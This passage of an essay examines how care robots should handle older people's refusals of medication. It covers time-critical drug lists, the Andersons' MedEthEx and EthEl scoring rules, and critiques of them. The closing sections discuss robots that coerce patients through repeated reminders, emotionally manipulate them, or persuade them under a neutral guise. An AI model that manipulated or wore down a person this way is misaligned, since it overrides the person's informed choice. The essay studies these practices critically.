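Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, has a simpler deadline. A patient can still take a missed dose until midnight, but after that should wait for the next one. Anyone who misses more than one dose should contact the clinic.

Without enough insulin, the body burns fat and acids build up in the blood, a condition called ketoacidosis. HSSIB's *Insulin*, a 2026 report from England's patient safety investigators, describes a patient who couldn't inject because of a trapped nerve. The patient spent a night stuck in a chair before being found, and went to hospital with ketoacidosis and severe physical harm. How late a dose can be depends on the type of insulin. Insulin degludec, a very long-acting type, allows some flexibility as long as injections are at least eight hours apart, while a short-acting dose has to match a meal.

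### Official lists of time-critical medicines

In 2010 the National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), then the NHS safety watchdog, told hospitals to identify their critical medicines. It also graded classes of medicine green, amber or red by how much harm a delay or omission could do, with separate grades for a dose that was not on time, a dose more than two hours late, and a dose the patient never received. This is better than one label per drug, because a refusal can become more serious as the dose gets later.

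Federal guidance expected American hospitals to give every scheduled medicine within 30 minutes of its due time, although relatively few medicines needed such exact timing. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) surveyed almost 18,000 nurses in 2010. Its *Acute Care Guidelines for Timely Administration of Scheduled Medications* (2011) reports that many felt pressure to take shortcuts to meet the deadline, and that the shortcuts caused errors, some of them harmful.

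*Updated Guidance on Medication Administration* (2011), from the federal agency CMS, dropped the uniform rule. It kept the 30-minute window only for time-critical medicines, where a longer delay or an early dose might cause harm or seriously weaken the effect. For other medicines, hospitals could allow one or two hours either side of the scheduled time. A robot that treated every refusal as urgent would repeat the mistake of the uniform rule, because carers would have to rush even when someone refused a vitamin tablet.

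British emergency doctors use the word MISSED to remember their list of time-critical medicines, which appears in RCEM's *Time Critical Medications 2023-26 National Quality Improvement Programme Information Pack* (2025). The letters stand for movement disorders, immunosuppressants, sugar (meaning insulin), steroids, epilepsy and DOACs (a group of anticoagulants). The D also covers warfarin.

PrescQIPP's guidance for care homes groups medicines by whether a dose can be late or missed. Insulin, Parkinson's drugs and opioids for severe pain must not be late or missed. Epilepsy drugs, anticoagulants and weekly methotrexate must not be missed, but a delay is not critical. Under the guidance, staff should wake a sleeping resident only for a critical medicine.

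These lists don't fully agree, and Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Defining time critical medicines* says there is no nationally agreed list or universal definition. It also says that busy staff are reluctant to use a list that is too long. A long list would be too much for the people who receive the software's reports, even though the software can handle it easily.

### What omitted doses do

The best-known British figures come from the NPSA. Between September 2006 and June 2009, it received reports of 27 deaths and 68 cases of severe harm linked to late or missing medicines, plus about 21,000 less serious cases (Triggle, 2010, *Hospitals rapped for failing to give patients medicines*). Deaths and severe harm made up roughly one in 220 reports. This isn't the risk per missed dose, because staff don't report most harmless omissions. The PJ Pod's *Spotlight* (2024), a pharmacy podcast, put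 recorded deaths from delayed or omitted doses at 17 in 2022/23.

In *Persistent risks to safe insulin care in hospitals*, HSSIB says it was told that about 1 in 25 hospital patients with type 1 diabetes develop ketoacidosis because they get too little insulin or none. That figure combines missed doses with doses that are too small, and hospital patients are often already ill, so it would be a poor estimate of the risk from one refusal at home.

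RCEM's *Time Critical Medication QIP 2025 National Report* (2026) covers about 18,000 patients on levodopa or insulin in 122 emergency departments. Only 34% of doses came within 30 minutes of the right time. Of the doses that staff had to give, 40% were more than six hours late or never given. Patients who gave themselves levodopa took 78% of their doses on time. They were probably well enough to manage, which explains some of the difference, but the result still suggests that leaving a person in charge of her medicine can improve its timing.

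We can learn little about refusals from the audit, though, because it excludes doses omitted for a "medical decision", and its instructions give a patient's refusal as an example of one. Its figures mostly cover patients whom a crowded hospital failed to give their medicine. A person who refuses may have a reason that makes missing the dose less harmful, or even beneficial. But she may also go on refusing for weeks, long after a hospital would have corrected its mistake. Statistics about omissions therefore don't directly measure the danger of refusals.

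### Why a fixed label misleads

The urgency of a dose can depend on why the patient takes the drug. Aspirin is time-critical in an acute stroke but much less so when someone takes it daily to prevent another stroke, according to the Specialist Pharmacy Service. Doctors prescribe valproate, lamotrigine and carbamazepine for both seizures and psychiatric conditions, and Humber Teaching NHS Foundation Trust, in northern England, treats them as critical only when patients take them for seizures. A robot therefore needs the diagnosis as well as the drug's name to apply the right rule.

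Grading whole classes of drugs makes this worse. To compare leaflets with the NPSA's grades, Albassam and Hughes gave each class the grade of its riskiest member. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it meant that both painkillers and drugs for high blood pressure and heart failure were graded red. A robot using those grades would treat a refused paracetamol as a possible catastrophe.

Insulin is the clearest case where labelling a medicine "critical" could do harm. Suppose a woman with diabetes refuses her mealtime insulin at noon. Because insulin is labelled "critical" in the robot's database, the robot reminds her, explains the danger of ketoacidosis and reminds her again until she gives in. But she hasn't eaten since breakfast and doesn't intend to. Refusing was safer, because short-acting insulin without food can make her blood glucose fall until she is confused or unconscious.

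This is a realistic worry for the people most likely to have a care robot. HSSIB found that failing memory led some people to forget their insulin and others to forget to eat. Someone with type 1 diabetes still needs her long-acting insulin when she isn't eating, so the robot shouldn't cancel insulin whenever she leaves lunch untouched. It should find out whether she has eaten, get a glucose reading if it can, and pass both to someone who knows her treatment.

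Community nurses told HSSIB that they thought some patients with type 2 diabetes were on insulin unnecessarily, and one project that stopped unnecessary insulin reduced hospital admissions. For patients who don't need insulin, a refusal might prompt a review that their doctor should already have done.

### A refusal can be a warning

A person may refuse a medicine because it is making her ill. PrescQIPP tells care home staff to ask why, since the answer may reveal trouble swallowing or a side effect such as dizziness or a strange taste. The remedy might be a liquid version, a different drug or no drug. The guidance gives statins, which lower cholesterol, as an example of a medicine that a resident and prescriber might agree to stop.

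The 78-year-old woman described earlier, who refuses her blood-pressure tablet, has swollen ankles. Amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug, often causes this, so she may have noticed a side effect and be refusing for a sensible reason. Swelling can also be a sign of heart failure, in which case she needs a doctor for a different reason. A robot that simply persuaded her to take the tablet would miss useful information that it might have learned by asking about her ankles.

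A woman who refuses a medicine may have spotted a mistake. Methotrexate for arthritis is a weekly medicine, and taking it daily can be fatal. Suppose someone enters it in the robot's schedule as a daily tablet. When the robot brings the second dose, the woman says, "I had that yesterday." Her refusal is the last safeguard against an overdose, and a robot with a script for overcoming reluctance would press her to take the tablet.

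Methotrexate, insulin and warfarin are all on lists of medicines that people mustn't miss, and all three can kill if someone takes too much. A medicine's importance is therefore a poor reason for a robot to press harder on its own, but a much better reason to involve someone who can check the prescription and examine the patient. That protects the patient whether the mistake was refusing the medicine or offering it.

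It is hard to know how often refusals reveal such problems. Many will have ordinary causes, such as a bad mood, a bitter taste or visitors at the door. A robot can't tell in advance which kind of refusal it is dealing with, but asking "What's putting you off it today?" takes little time.

### Urgency doesn't cancel the right to refuse

If a refused dose is vital, that is a reason to tell a human sooner. Claiming that the person must take it needs a separate argument, because danger alone doesn't take away a capable person's right to refuse, even on the sliding scale.

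Staff told HSSIB that they found it hard to judge capacity when patients refused insulin, and that training had not prepared them well. Some believed they had to assume capacity, but legal advice to the investigation was that this presumption doesn't stop staff from considering capacity when they have reason to. Families described the danger of accepting refusals too readily. One woman had previously harmed herself by not taking insulin, and her family felt that professionals had treated a symptom of her mental illness as a series of bad choices.

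A prompt report gives a qualified person time to investigate the refusal. Say a man with type 1 diabetes refuses his morning insulin and the robot tells his nurse within minutes. She can ask whether he has eaten, whether he is ill or in despair, and whether he understands what may happen by evening. She may find that he lacks capacity today, or that he would accept a different injection device. If he has capacity, is informed and still refuses, his refusal stands. She can offer glucose checks and agree with him on when he would want an ambulance.

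The case for reporting a refusal depends on what a human might still discover or change, as well as on the drug. A report is sometimes pointless because the nurse may end up facing the same refusal as the robot. If the patient has already discussed the decision with his doctor and nothing has changed, repeating an urgent report gives staff no new information, however dangerous the missed dose. A new fever or sudden confusion would justify another report.

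## How did the first robots decide when to report?

The Andersons' robots compared scores to decide whether to leave a patient alone or e-mail a doctor. The rule for comparing the scores came from an earlier program that did not involve robots. Ethicists had judged how doctors should respond when patients refuse treatment, and machine learning turned a few of those judgements into a general rule.

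*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises a health worker when a competent adult patient has rejected a recommended treatment. The worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final, but can't force the treatment.

The team had already written a utilitarian program called Jeremy. For each person an action would affect, it multiplied the estimated pleasure or displeasure by its likelihood, then added up the results. The team didn't build on Jeremy because a simple total can justify sacrificing one person for the sake of others, but they kept the idea of using numbers to rate how strongly an action affects someone.

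### How MedEthEx scores a refusal

MedEthEx scores two actions, trying again and accepting the refusal, on three duties. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation of a duty to +2 for the greatest satisfaction of it.

An action scores +2 for nonmaleficence if it will probably prevent severe harm and −2 if it will probably allow preventable severe harm. Beneficence works the same way for improvements in the patient's quality of life. Milder effects score +1 or −1, and an action that makes no difference scores 0.

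Autonomy has only three possible scores. Trying again gets −1. Accepting the refusal gets +2 if the health worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if she doesn't.

To make a fully autonomous decision, a patient must have capacity, understand the situation well enough, and be sufficiently free of both outside and internal constraints. Outside constraints include family pressure and lack of money. Internal ones include pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears and values that will probably change. So a woman who has capacity but refuses a drug because she can't afford the next packet hasn't made a fully autonomous decision.

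Three levels of harm (none, some, severe), three levels of lost benefit and two kinds of refusal make 18 possible cases. The team gave the program the right answers to four of them, taken from Buchanan and Brock's work on deciding for others and from the project's own ethicist. Each set of scores in the table lists nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| What the patient refuses | Why | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
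|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him | Long-standing religious beliefs | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept |
| A medicine that would only ease some symptoms of a virus | False rumours that it is unsafe | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain | He has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again |
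| Safe surgery to remove a very large growth on his face | He is resigned to being an outcast, and his doctor suspects depression | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again |

### From four cases to a rule

The team used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules from examples. Each case gives one example of a correct preference between two actions, and swapping the actions gives an example of an incorrect one, so four cases yield eight examples.

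The program uses the differences between the scores. For the antibiotic, it subtracts the scores for trying again from the scores for accepting and gets (−4, −4, 3). Accepting is 4 points worse on each of the first two duties and 3 points better on autonomy.

The program starts with a rule under which every action is preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule no longer gives any wrong answers. If this also excludes a right answer, the program adds another clause to cover it. The finished rule has four clauses, and one action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet all the minimums in at least one clause. The names in the first column are only descriptive.

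| Clause | Minimum for nonmaleficence | Minimum for beneficence | Minimum for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Low stakes | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Harm | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| Large benefit | −4 | 3 | −2 |

A minimum of −4 is no restriction, because no difference can be lower. The full-autonomy clause therefore ignores harm and benefit altogether.

The clauses mean that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. She should therefore accept the refusal in 11 of the 18 cases and try again in the other seven. The 11 are all nine fully autonomous refusals, plus the two others in which there is no harm to prevent and the patient would lose little or nothing.

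If a patient's refusal of a life-saving drug is fully autonomous, accepting it scores 3 points higher on autonomy than trying again, which is enough by itself to justify accepting. If the same patient refuses because of a false rumour, accepting scores only +1 for autonomy. Trying again then scores 4 points higher on avoiding harm, 4 higher on benefit and 2 lower on autonomy. This satisfies the harm clause, so the doctor should try again.

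Suppose a robot's designers treat reporting a refused painkiller as a serious violation of autonomy. Notifying a supervisor scores (0, 1, −2) and not notifying scores (0, −1, 2). Not notifying leads by (0, −2, 4), so the robot should not report the refusal. That is sensible for a painkiller, but with the same autonomy scores, a life-saving drug would give (−4, −4, 4), and the robot still could not report the refusal.

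Simplifying all this by adding up each action's scores gives the wrong result for the man with religious objections. Trying again would total 3 and accepting would total −2, so the doctor would have to keep pressing him. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a critique of the Andersons' approach, uses this simplification when it explains how their robot works.

Giving the duties different weights doesn't help either. Let *n* be the weight of a point of nonmaleficence and *a* the weight of a point of autonomy, and consider only cases where no benefit is at stake. For the robot to challenge a refusal that is less than fully autonomous and would cause some harm, 2*n* must be greater than 2*a*. For it to accept a fully autonomous refusal that would cause severe harm, 3*a* must be greater than 4*n*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, which is why the team wanted a method that could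 learn separate clauses.

### Turning advice for doctors into a rule for robots

The Andersons then used the rule in EthEl, an eldercare system that decides when to remind someone to take a medicine and when to tell a supervisor about a refusal. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they explain that notifying the supervisor corresponds to "trying again" in the original dilemma.

The two actions are less alike than this suggests. A doctor who tries again keeps the conversation private, whereas a report brings in someone else. The doctor can also learn that the patient believed a rumour, which may change her view of whether the refusal was fully autonomous. EthEl has no comparable way to find out why a patient refused.

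*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* gives the starting values as (0, 0, −1) for reminding and (0, 0, 2) for not reminding, so the two options differ by 3 on autonomy from the start. If the robot used the MedEthEx clauses and those autonomy scores never changed, it would never remind anyone, however dangerous the missed dose became.

The Nao robot that the Andersons demonstrated in 2010 used a different rule, without the test of full autonomy. According to their article in Scientific American, a care robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever not challenging it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. In terms of the clauses, the robot acts if acting scores at least 1 higher than not acting on nonmaleficence, or at least 3 higher on beneficence, whatever the autonomy scores are.

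Like MedEthEx, the Nao version assumes a competent adult, but it doesn't check whether this particular decision is fully autonomous. MedEthEx would recommend that a doctor accept the religious man's refusal of the antibiotic, and Nao would e-mail the doctor about it.

The change has a good defence. A robot can't reliably tell whether someone has understood the risks or is afraid of her son, so it makes sense for it to report the refusal to the doctor, who can find out. On this view, the robot leaves the doctor to apply the test and doesn't itself decide that harm matters more than an informed refusal.

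This works for a first report but less well for later ones. Suppose a man refuses a daily heart drug for religious reasons, and his doctor has talked to him and accepted his decision. The next morning the possible harm is the same, so the robot reports him again. None of the inputs the Andersons list lets the doctor record that she has accepted the refusal. She could stop the e-mails by entering "none" for the harm, but that would be false and might mislead the next person who reads the settings.

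The defence also doesn't justify more reminders. The Nao principle covers reminders as well as reports, but reminding the man again doesn't put the question to anyone better able to answer it.

### One refusal, hour by hour

A supervisor, usually a doctor, gives the robot five pieces of information about each medicine:

- when the patient should take it
- the most harm that missing it could do (none, some or considerable)
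- how many hours that harm would take to happen
- the most good that taking it could do
- how many hours it would take to lose that good

The robot uses these to change its scores as the hours pass. The scores for reminding go up and the scores for not reminding go down. Once the patient has ignored a reminder, the scores for notifying and not notifying start to change in the same way.

Suppose a woman refuses a heart drug due at 8 a.m. Her doctor has entered "considerable" for the harm, which counts as 2, and five hours for the time. The hourly change in the scores depends on these two numbers, and the simplest function divides the harm by the time. The nonmaleficence score for acting then rises by 0.4 an hour, and the score for doing nothing falls by 0.4. The table assumes that the robot checks its scores on the hour and that the scores for reporting start from zero when she refuses.

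| Time | Action under consideration | Score for acting | Score for not acting | Difference | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | Remind | 0 | 0 | 0 | Waits |
| 9 a.m. | Remind | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | Waits |
| 10 a.m. | Remind | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 | Reminds her, and she refuses |
| 11 a.m. | Report | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | Waits |
| Noon | Report | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 | E-mails the doctor |

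The harm reaches its maximum at 1 p.m., so the doctor has an hour. If she needs two hours to read the message and get there, the robot should have sent it by 11 a.m. But the robot can't account for this, because her response time isn't one of its inputs.

Small programming choices can change when the robot reports. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* describes scores that move in whole steps, from 0 to 1 to 2. With whole steps, the woman's score would first change after two and a half hours. The robot would remind her at 10:30 a.m. and e-mail the doctor at 1 p.m., just as the harm reached its maximum. A designer could avoid this delay by carrying the earlier score over when she refuses, but then the robot would report her immediately after the first reminder.

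The result is better for the painkiller. If the painkiller can do only "some" good and missing it does no harm, the difference on beneficence never exceeds 2. The robot needs a difference of 3, so it never e-mails anyone about the painkiller.

Another oddity is that the doctor enters the most harm that could occur but not how likely it is. One missed anti-seizure tablet might cause a seizure, but usually doesn't. A cautious doctor would enter "considerable", and the robot would treat the dose like one that would almost certainly cause harm if missed. Jeremy, the team's earlier utilitarian program, accounted for likelihood by multiplying each estimate by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The team could easily have added that step to the robot, although someone would have had to supply a probability for each patient.

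### Testing the rules on ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general tool for producing such rules. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and states which action is better. The program works out the duties and the range of scores from these answers, whereas MedEthEx began with three duties and a fixed range.

GenEth checks for contradictions. If the ethicist gives opposite answers for two cases with identical scores, either one of the answers is wrong or the description of the cases is incomplete. If the description is incomplete, she must add a feature or allow finer degrees of an existing one.

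This could help with the man whose doctor has already accepted his refusal, but only if an ethicist thinks to enter both his first refusal and his tenth. The drug and the danger would be the same in both cases, but the ethicist would say that the robot should report only the first. GenEth would find a contradiction, and the ethicist would have to add a feature such as "a clinician has already discussed this".

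To test the rules, the Andersons wrote 28 multiple-choice questions about four subjects: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and cars that can take control from the driver. Five ethicists answered all of them. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the system's. On every question, most of the ethicists gave the same answer as the system, and on 17 of the 28, all five did.

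The figure should be discounted somewhat, because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without her, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%, and the other four each agreed with the system between 75% and 89% of the time. About 60% of the questions were also cases that the Andersons had used for training, so the system was bound to give the answers the project considered right. A fairer test would have used only new cases and outside ethicists.

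The Andersons thought they could get more agreement by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That may be true, since people often disagree because they imagine different situations. But the rewording could also make the test easier to pass, because ethicists would not have to work out for themselves which features matter.

The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again or accept a patient's refusal. Anderson and Anderson play this down, arguing that people are less likely to use an autonomous system for something so sensitive. They count medication reminders among the subjects better suited to machines, and the ethicists agreed more about those.

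But EthEl's rule for reporting was adapted from the treatment-refusal dilemma, with "notify" in place of "try again". If ethicists disagree about when a doctor should challenge a refusal, it would be surprising if they agreed about when a robot should. Perhaps they see a reminder as too minor to argue about. It would have been useful to ask them separately about reminding and reporting.

The test measured whether ethicists who read short descriptions chose the same answers as the system. No patients took part, and nobody lived with a robot that acted on those answers.

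### The later robot

By 2017 the Andersons were working with Vincent Berenz, of the Max Planck Institute, on a robot that compared everything it could do. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give it six actions:

- charge its battery
- remind the patient about medicine
- engage with the patient
- warn the patient
- notify a supervisor
- seek a task

The robot turns what it perceives into a table that scores each action on seven duties. It then uses the principle to compare the actions in pairs, ranks them all from these comparisons, and carries out the top one. When its perceptions change, it recalculates the scores.

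Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, argue that a robot should rank all its possible actions in this way at each moment. Even a routine choice can affect someone. If the robot spends the morning looking for tasks and its battery runs out at noon, it can't report a refusal a few minutes later. A robot that applied ethics only when a patient refused would overlook the effects of these earlier choices.

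The added option of warning the patient is useful when she refuses medication. MedEthEx had given −1 to every challenge, but in the sample scores warning gets −1 for autonomy and notifying gets −2, so the designers now treated a report as more intrusive than speaking to the patient directly. A warning could also let her object before a message goes to her doctor, or explain that she took the tablet an hour ago. But it could become a threat if the robot uses it to make her give in.

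*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports that the system was used in both a simulated and a real robot. This shows that a machine can rank its actions by an explicit principle and act on that ranking. Whether the ranking is right still depends on the scores and on the cases from which the principle was derived.

### Whose intuitions?

The most common objection to the Andersons' method is that it starts from ethicists' intuitions about what is right. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University agree with the Andersons that machines need explicit principles, but object that intuitions conflict. They would instead derive the principles by testing whether the reasons for an action are coherent. In their view, a robot might not violate a patient's autonomy by notifying a supervisor.

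The man with the growth on his face illustrates the problem. The team says the doctor should try again, because surgery could transform his life and his refusal probably comes from depression. Someone else might think that he has come to terms with his face and that other people should stop rejecting him. Both could accept that the surgery is safe and still disagree about whether his resignation makes his decision less autonomous. The score of +1 fixes the answer to that question before the program learns anything.

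The Andersons have several answers. They point out in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that ethicists agree about many cases, and that medical ethics has more agreement than most fields because hospitals have had to resolve real disputes. When people disagree, writing down the features and scores may show exactly what they disagree about, as it does for the man with the growth. If there is still no consensus, machines probably shouldn't be allowed to act in that area.

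That last answer may restrict robots more than the Andersons wanted. Their own ethicists disagreed most about refusal of treatment, so by this standard a robot should do very little on its own about a contested refusal, and the case for passing it to a human becomes better than the case for persuading the patient. Yet a report is an action too, so ethicists would also have to agree about when to send one.

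Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, would ask the people who receive care, their relatives and their carers which values matter to them, and doubts that ethicists are the right people to ask. An expert on bridges knows more about bridges than other people do, but it is less clear what an expert on ethics knows about how an old woman should live.

One worry about this approach is that people's preferences can adapt to bad conditions. An old man who thinks he is useless may say that he doesn't deserve treatment, and a robot that only recorded his preference would leave him worse off. Misselhorn would address this by discussing such views with people in interviews and groups, without handing the decision back to experts.

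She also objects that the learned rule is the same for everyone. Someone afraid of falling might welcome frequent checks from a robot when she stops moving about, but someone who values her independence might find them infuriating. The Andersons' system can learn a rule from cases, but it then applies that rule to both people in the same way.

### Few cases and hand-set scores

Training MedEthEx on four cases is less of a problem than it sounds, because there are only 18 possible cases and anyone can check the answers to all of them in a few minutes. The team also expected to revise the rule if a new case contradicted it.

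The more serious problem is that real refusals vary in more ways than the 18 kinds can capture. Misselhorn notes that the three duties don't separate physical health from mental well-being, and leave out privacy, dignity and bodily integrity. Two refusals can have the same scores even though one report would go to a trusted nurse and the other to a son who controls his mother's money. GenEth lets ethicists add duties, and the later robot has seven. That addresses the number of duties, but the rule still can't respond to anything that was absent from the training cases.

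Because the problem is so small, it is also hard to tell how much the machine learning contributes. The Andersons regard the MedEthEx rule as a discovery because they believe nobody had stated it explicitly before. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* questions whether EthEl deserves credit for it. The rule is short enough that an ethicist could have written it after reading the four cases. The program adds a check that the rule gives consistent answers and a link from each answer to the case that supports it. A doctor could use that link to see why the robot e-mailed her.

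People also have to choose the scores by hand, and a different score can reverse the result. For the life-saving drug, raising the autonomy score from +1 to +2 changes the result from "try again" to "accept". In MedEthEx, health workers answer a series of questions to help them choose the scores, but they still have to use their judgement to answer "Is this decision fully autonomous?"

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* is surprisingly sympathetic to the use of numbers, because its own utilitarian alternative needs them too. It compares assigning them to answering a doctor who asks how bad a pain is on a scale from one to ten. The question is annoying, but most people can eventually give a number.

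The robot's designers decide how much a report violates a patient's autonomy, even though patients rate their own pain. It would be simple to ask a patient, before she has refused anything, how much she would mind a message to her doctor. She might well give a different score for a message to her daughter.

### Doctors' standing instructions

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins raised the more basic objection that developers hadn't given good reasons for building machines that make moral decisions, known as artificial moral agents. One of their examples was a care robot whose patient asks for a fourth glass of wine.

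In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, the Andersons reply that the wine example supports their method because it is a real dilemma of the kind a learned principle is supposed to resolve. Respect for autonomy favours pouring the wine, but the duty to prevent harm may count against it. They treat the doctor's standing instruction to contact her once the man has drunk more than a set amount as important information for the decision.

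A standing instruction like this has advantages over a general principle. The doctor knows which drugs the man takes and whether he has been depressed, and she can change the limit if his condition changes. If something goes wrong, it is also clear who set the limit.

But it gives the critics part of what they want. Once the doctor has specified the number of drinks, the robot only has to count them and send a message. It doesn't have to weigh autonomy against harm, because she has already done so. The same is true if she tells a robot to report two refused doses of a heart drug but never to report a refused painkiller.

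The Andersons could reasonably reply that no doctor can foresee everything, so the robot still needs a principle for cases the doctor's instructions don't cover. But those cases are also the most likely to involve something the ethicists never scored. When a refusal is unexpected, the robot might do better to ask the patient why and send the answer to the doctor.

The Andersons' example also leaves open whether the patient knows about the instruction. A man who has agreed that his doctor should be told about heavy drinking is in a different position from one who learns of the arrangement only when she calls.

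## Do repeated reminders, persuasion or a report wrong the person?

A man may feel wronged when he learns from his doctor's phone call that a robot has been reporting him, even if the call does him good. Someone could make a milder complaint about a robot that kept reminding her or talked her into taking a tablet. None of this involves force, so it isn't obvious what the wrong would be.

### When a reminder becomes pressure

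Marie, a fictional 78-year-old with leg ulcers, is grateful when her robot reminds her to take her antibiotics. Its reminders to put her leg up irritate her, because she hardly ever forgets and likes to get comfortable first. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, put her story and three others to 21 focus groups of older people and carers in Britain, France and the Netherlands. The groups were part of ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a home robot for older people.

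It makes sense for someone who has heard a reminder and refused to be irritated by a repeat, since she learns nothing new from it. One more offer can still be reasonable, because a woman who felt sick at eight may feel better at nine. But by the fifth offer, the main change is that she wants the robot to stop more than she did before.

Human carers also nag patients, but they get tired and have other people to see. One informal carer in France thought it an advantage that a robot could work ten hours a day without minding. Draper and Sorell see a danger in this, because a robot that wears someone down until she complies has coerced her. Their participants generally wanted a time limit on pressure from a robot, after which the person's own decision would stand.

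Five reminders may amount to coercion even though they contain no threat, because a woman can't easily get away from a robot that is kept in her home and fetches her drinks. If she swallows the tablet just to stop the reminders, she hasn't decided to accept the medicine.

Even a low limit on reminders per dose can allow many in total. If a robot repeats its reminder three times for each refused dose, a woman who refuses four doses a day will hear 84 repeats a week. A designer should therefore limit the total as well as the number per dose, and count a standing refusal of one drug as a single decision.

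The user could also control the reminders. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, suggest letting her switch off a robot's prompts to use a walking frame, and perhaps switch them on again later. For medicines, they suggest sensors that alert the user, rather than a distant carer, when she hasn't taken her tablets, so that she can decide whether to take them.

A reminder that depends on such a sensor is less annoying than an alarm clock, because it comes only if she has missed the dose. It gives her a chance to remember by herself and makes her less likely to take the tablet twice. But the robot has to watch her and store what it sees, so she gives up some privacy in exchange for fewer reminders.

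Occupational therapists, who help people manage everyday tasks, give only as much help as a person needs. Their scale has nine levels, from spoken support to doing everything for the person. Too little help, like too much, can reduce her autonomy, because she may be unable to do what she has chosen. Wilson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Supporting Human Autonomy in a Robot-Assisted Medication Sorting Task*, used this principle to design a robot that helps people sort pills into a weekly grid. The 31 people who tried the prototypes were students sorting pills, so the study didn't test what happens when someone refuses medication. Still, the principle suggests that a spoken cue helps a woman who forgets her medication, but repeating it gives nothing she needs to a woman who remembers and refuses.

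### Reasons, tricks and listening

Draper and Sorell describe persuasion between adults as giving someone reasons that justify changing her mind if she accepts them. It also means finding out why she disagrees and taking that seriously. Manipulation changes her decision without giving her better grounds for it, for example through guilt, flattery or a false scare.

One rough test for manipulation is whether the method would still work if the patient knew exactly what the robot was doing. "Without this tablet your hands will probably shake more by noon" is just as good a reason after she learns that a programmer wrote it. Wilson imagines tears from the robot SAM, but they would lose most of their effect on Patty once she remembered that SAM has no feelings to hurt. The test isn't perfect, because a robot could manipulate a patient with the truth, say by describing a stroke in detail every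 morning.

In Wilson's design, a fixed constraint blocks emotional manipulation, however well it might work. The robot simulates the results of each remaining action and adds up their value. It adjusts these values for empathy, and counts a harm more heavily if the action uses that harm as a means to its goal. Wilson expects that showing concern for Patty's worries could then score higher than reasoning with her. The design was still a plan, and Wilson had not yet tested it on medication.

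Listening could lead to more doses taken over a week than reasoning, even if it often fails on the first evening. As an invented example, suppose reasoning gets Patty to take her daily tablet half the time, or 3.5 doses a week on average. Listening has only a one in five chance of working tonight, but it builds enough trust that she accepts the tablet 60% of the time on the other six days, for an average of 0.2 + 3.6 = 3.8 doses. If she can't safely miss tonight's dose, a better weekly average doesn't make up for missing it, and the robot should contact someone while it listens.

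Listening can also become a persuasion technique. If SAM lets Patty talk only because talking makes people more likely to agree, she might reasonably feel tricked when she finds out. Her worries must be able to change what happens next. For example, SAM might stop bringing up the tablet for the evening, or offer to pass on her question about side effects.

Draper and Sorell make a similar complaint about coaxing someone with "let's do it together". Offering an arm to a man who is afraid of tripping addresses his fear, but offering to get wet with him when he dislikes walking in the rain ignores his objection and treats him like a child who only needs company. It would be even less excusable for a robot to say "let's take our tablet", because the robot isn't taking one.

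The focus groups were more relaxed about trickery between people. In another scenario, 89-year-old Frank has only one friend to talk to about fishing, and his daughter wants him to try an online forum. An older French participant suggested pretending to press the wrong button on the robot so that Frank would come across the forum by accident. *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People* (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, 2014) reports strong support for persuasion that came close to coercion, provided the person could still resist it. Paid carers who opposed force often did so because they thought it wouldn't work.

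This tolerance doesn't easily extend to medicine. Frank can look at the forum, dislike it and go back to his magazine, but a woman tricked into swallowing a tablet can't undo it. The groups accepted a way of giving Frank some experience of the forum before he chose, and disguising a tablet doesn't give the patient any experience on which to base a choice.

Participants also thought that persuasion was a human skill, which robots lacked. That is out of date, at least for conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments on political subjects, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message from one. These findings may not apply to refused medication, because a woman whose tablet makes her dizzy has evidence of her own, and a good argument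 won't stop the dizziness.

One trial about a health choice shows how easily a persuasive machine can seem impartial. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) compared how well a chatbot and a written message encouraged people to get screened. The researchers told the chatbot group to expect a "neutral, non-judgmental" AI, though they had picked the model to make the AI conditions as persuasive as possible. The written message drew on each reader's age, education, politics and health, and readers didn't know beforehand that an AI had written it.

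A care robot would know a great deal about the person it was talking to, including when she is tired and whom she misses. If its makers want her to take the tablet, it should tell her so. Saying "Your doctor would like you to take this, and I've been set up to encourage you" is a little clumsy, but it lets her take the robot's purpose into account when she judges its advice.

### The case that a report violates nothing

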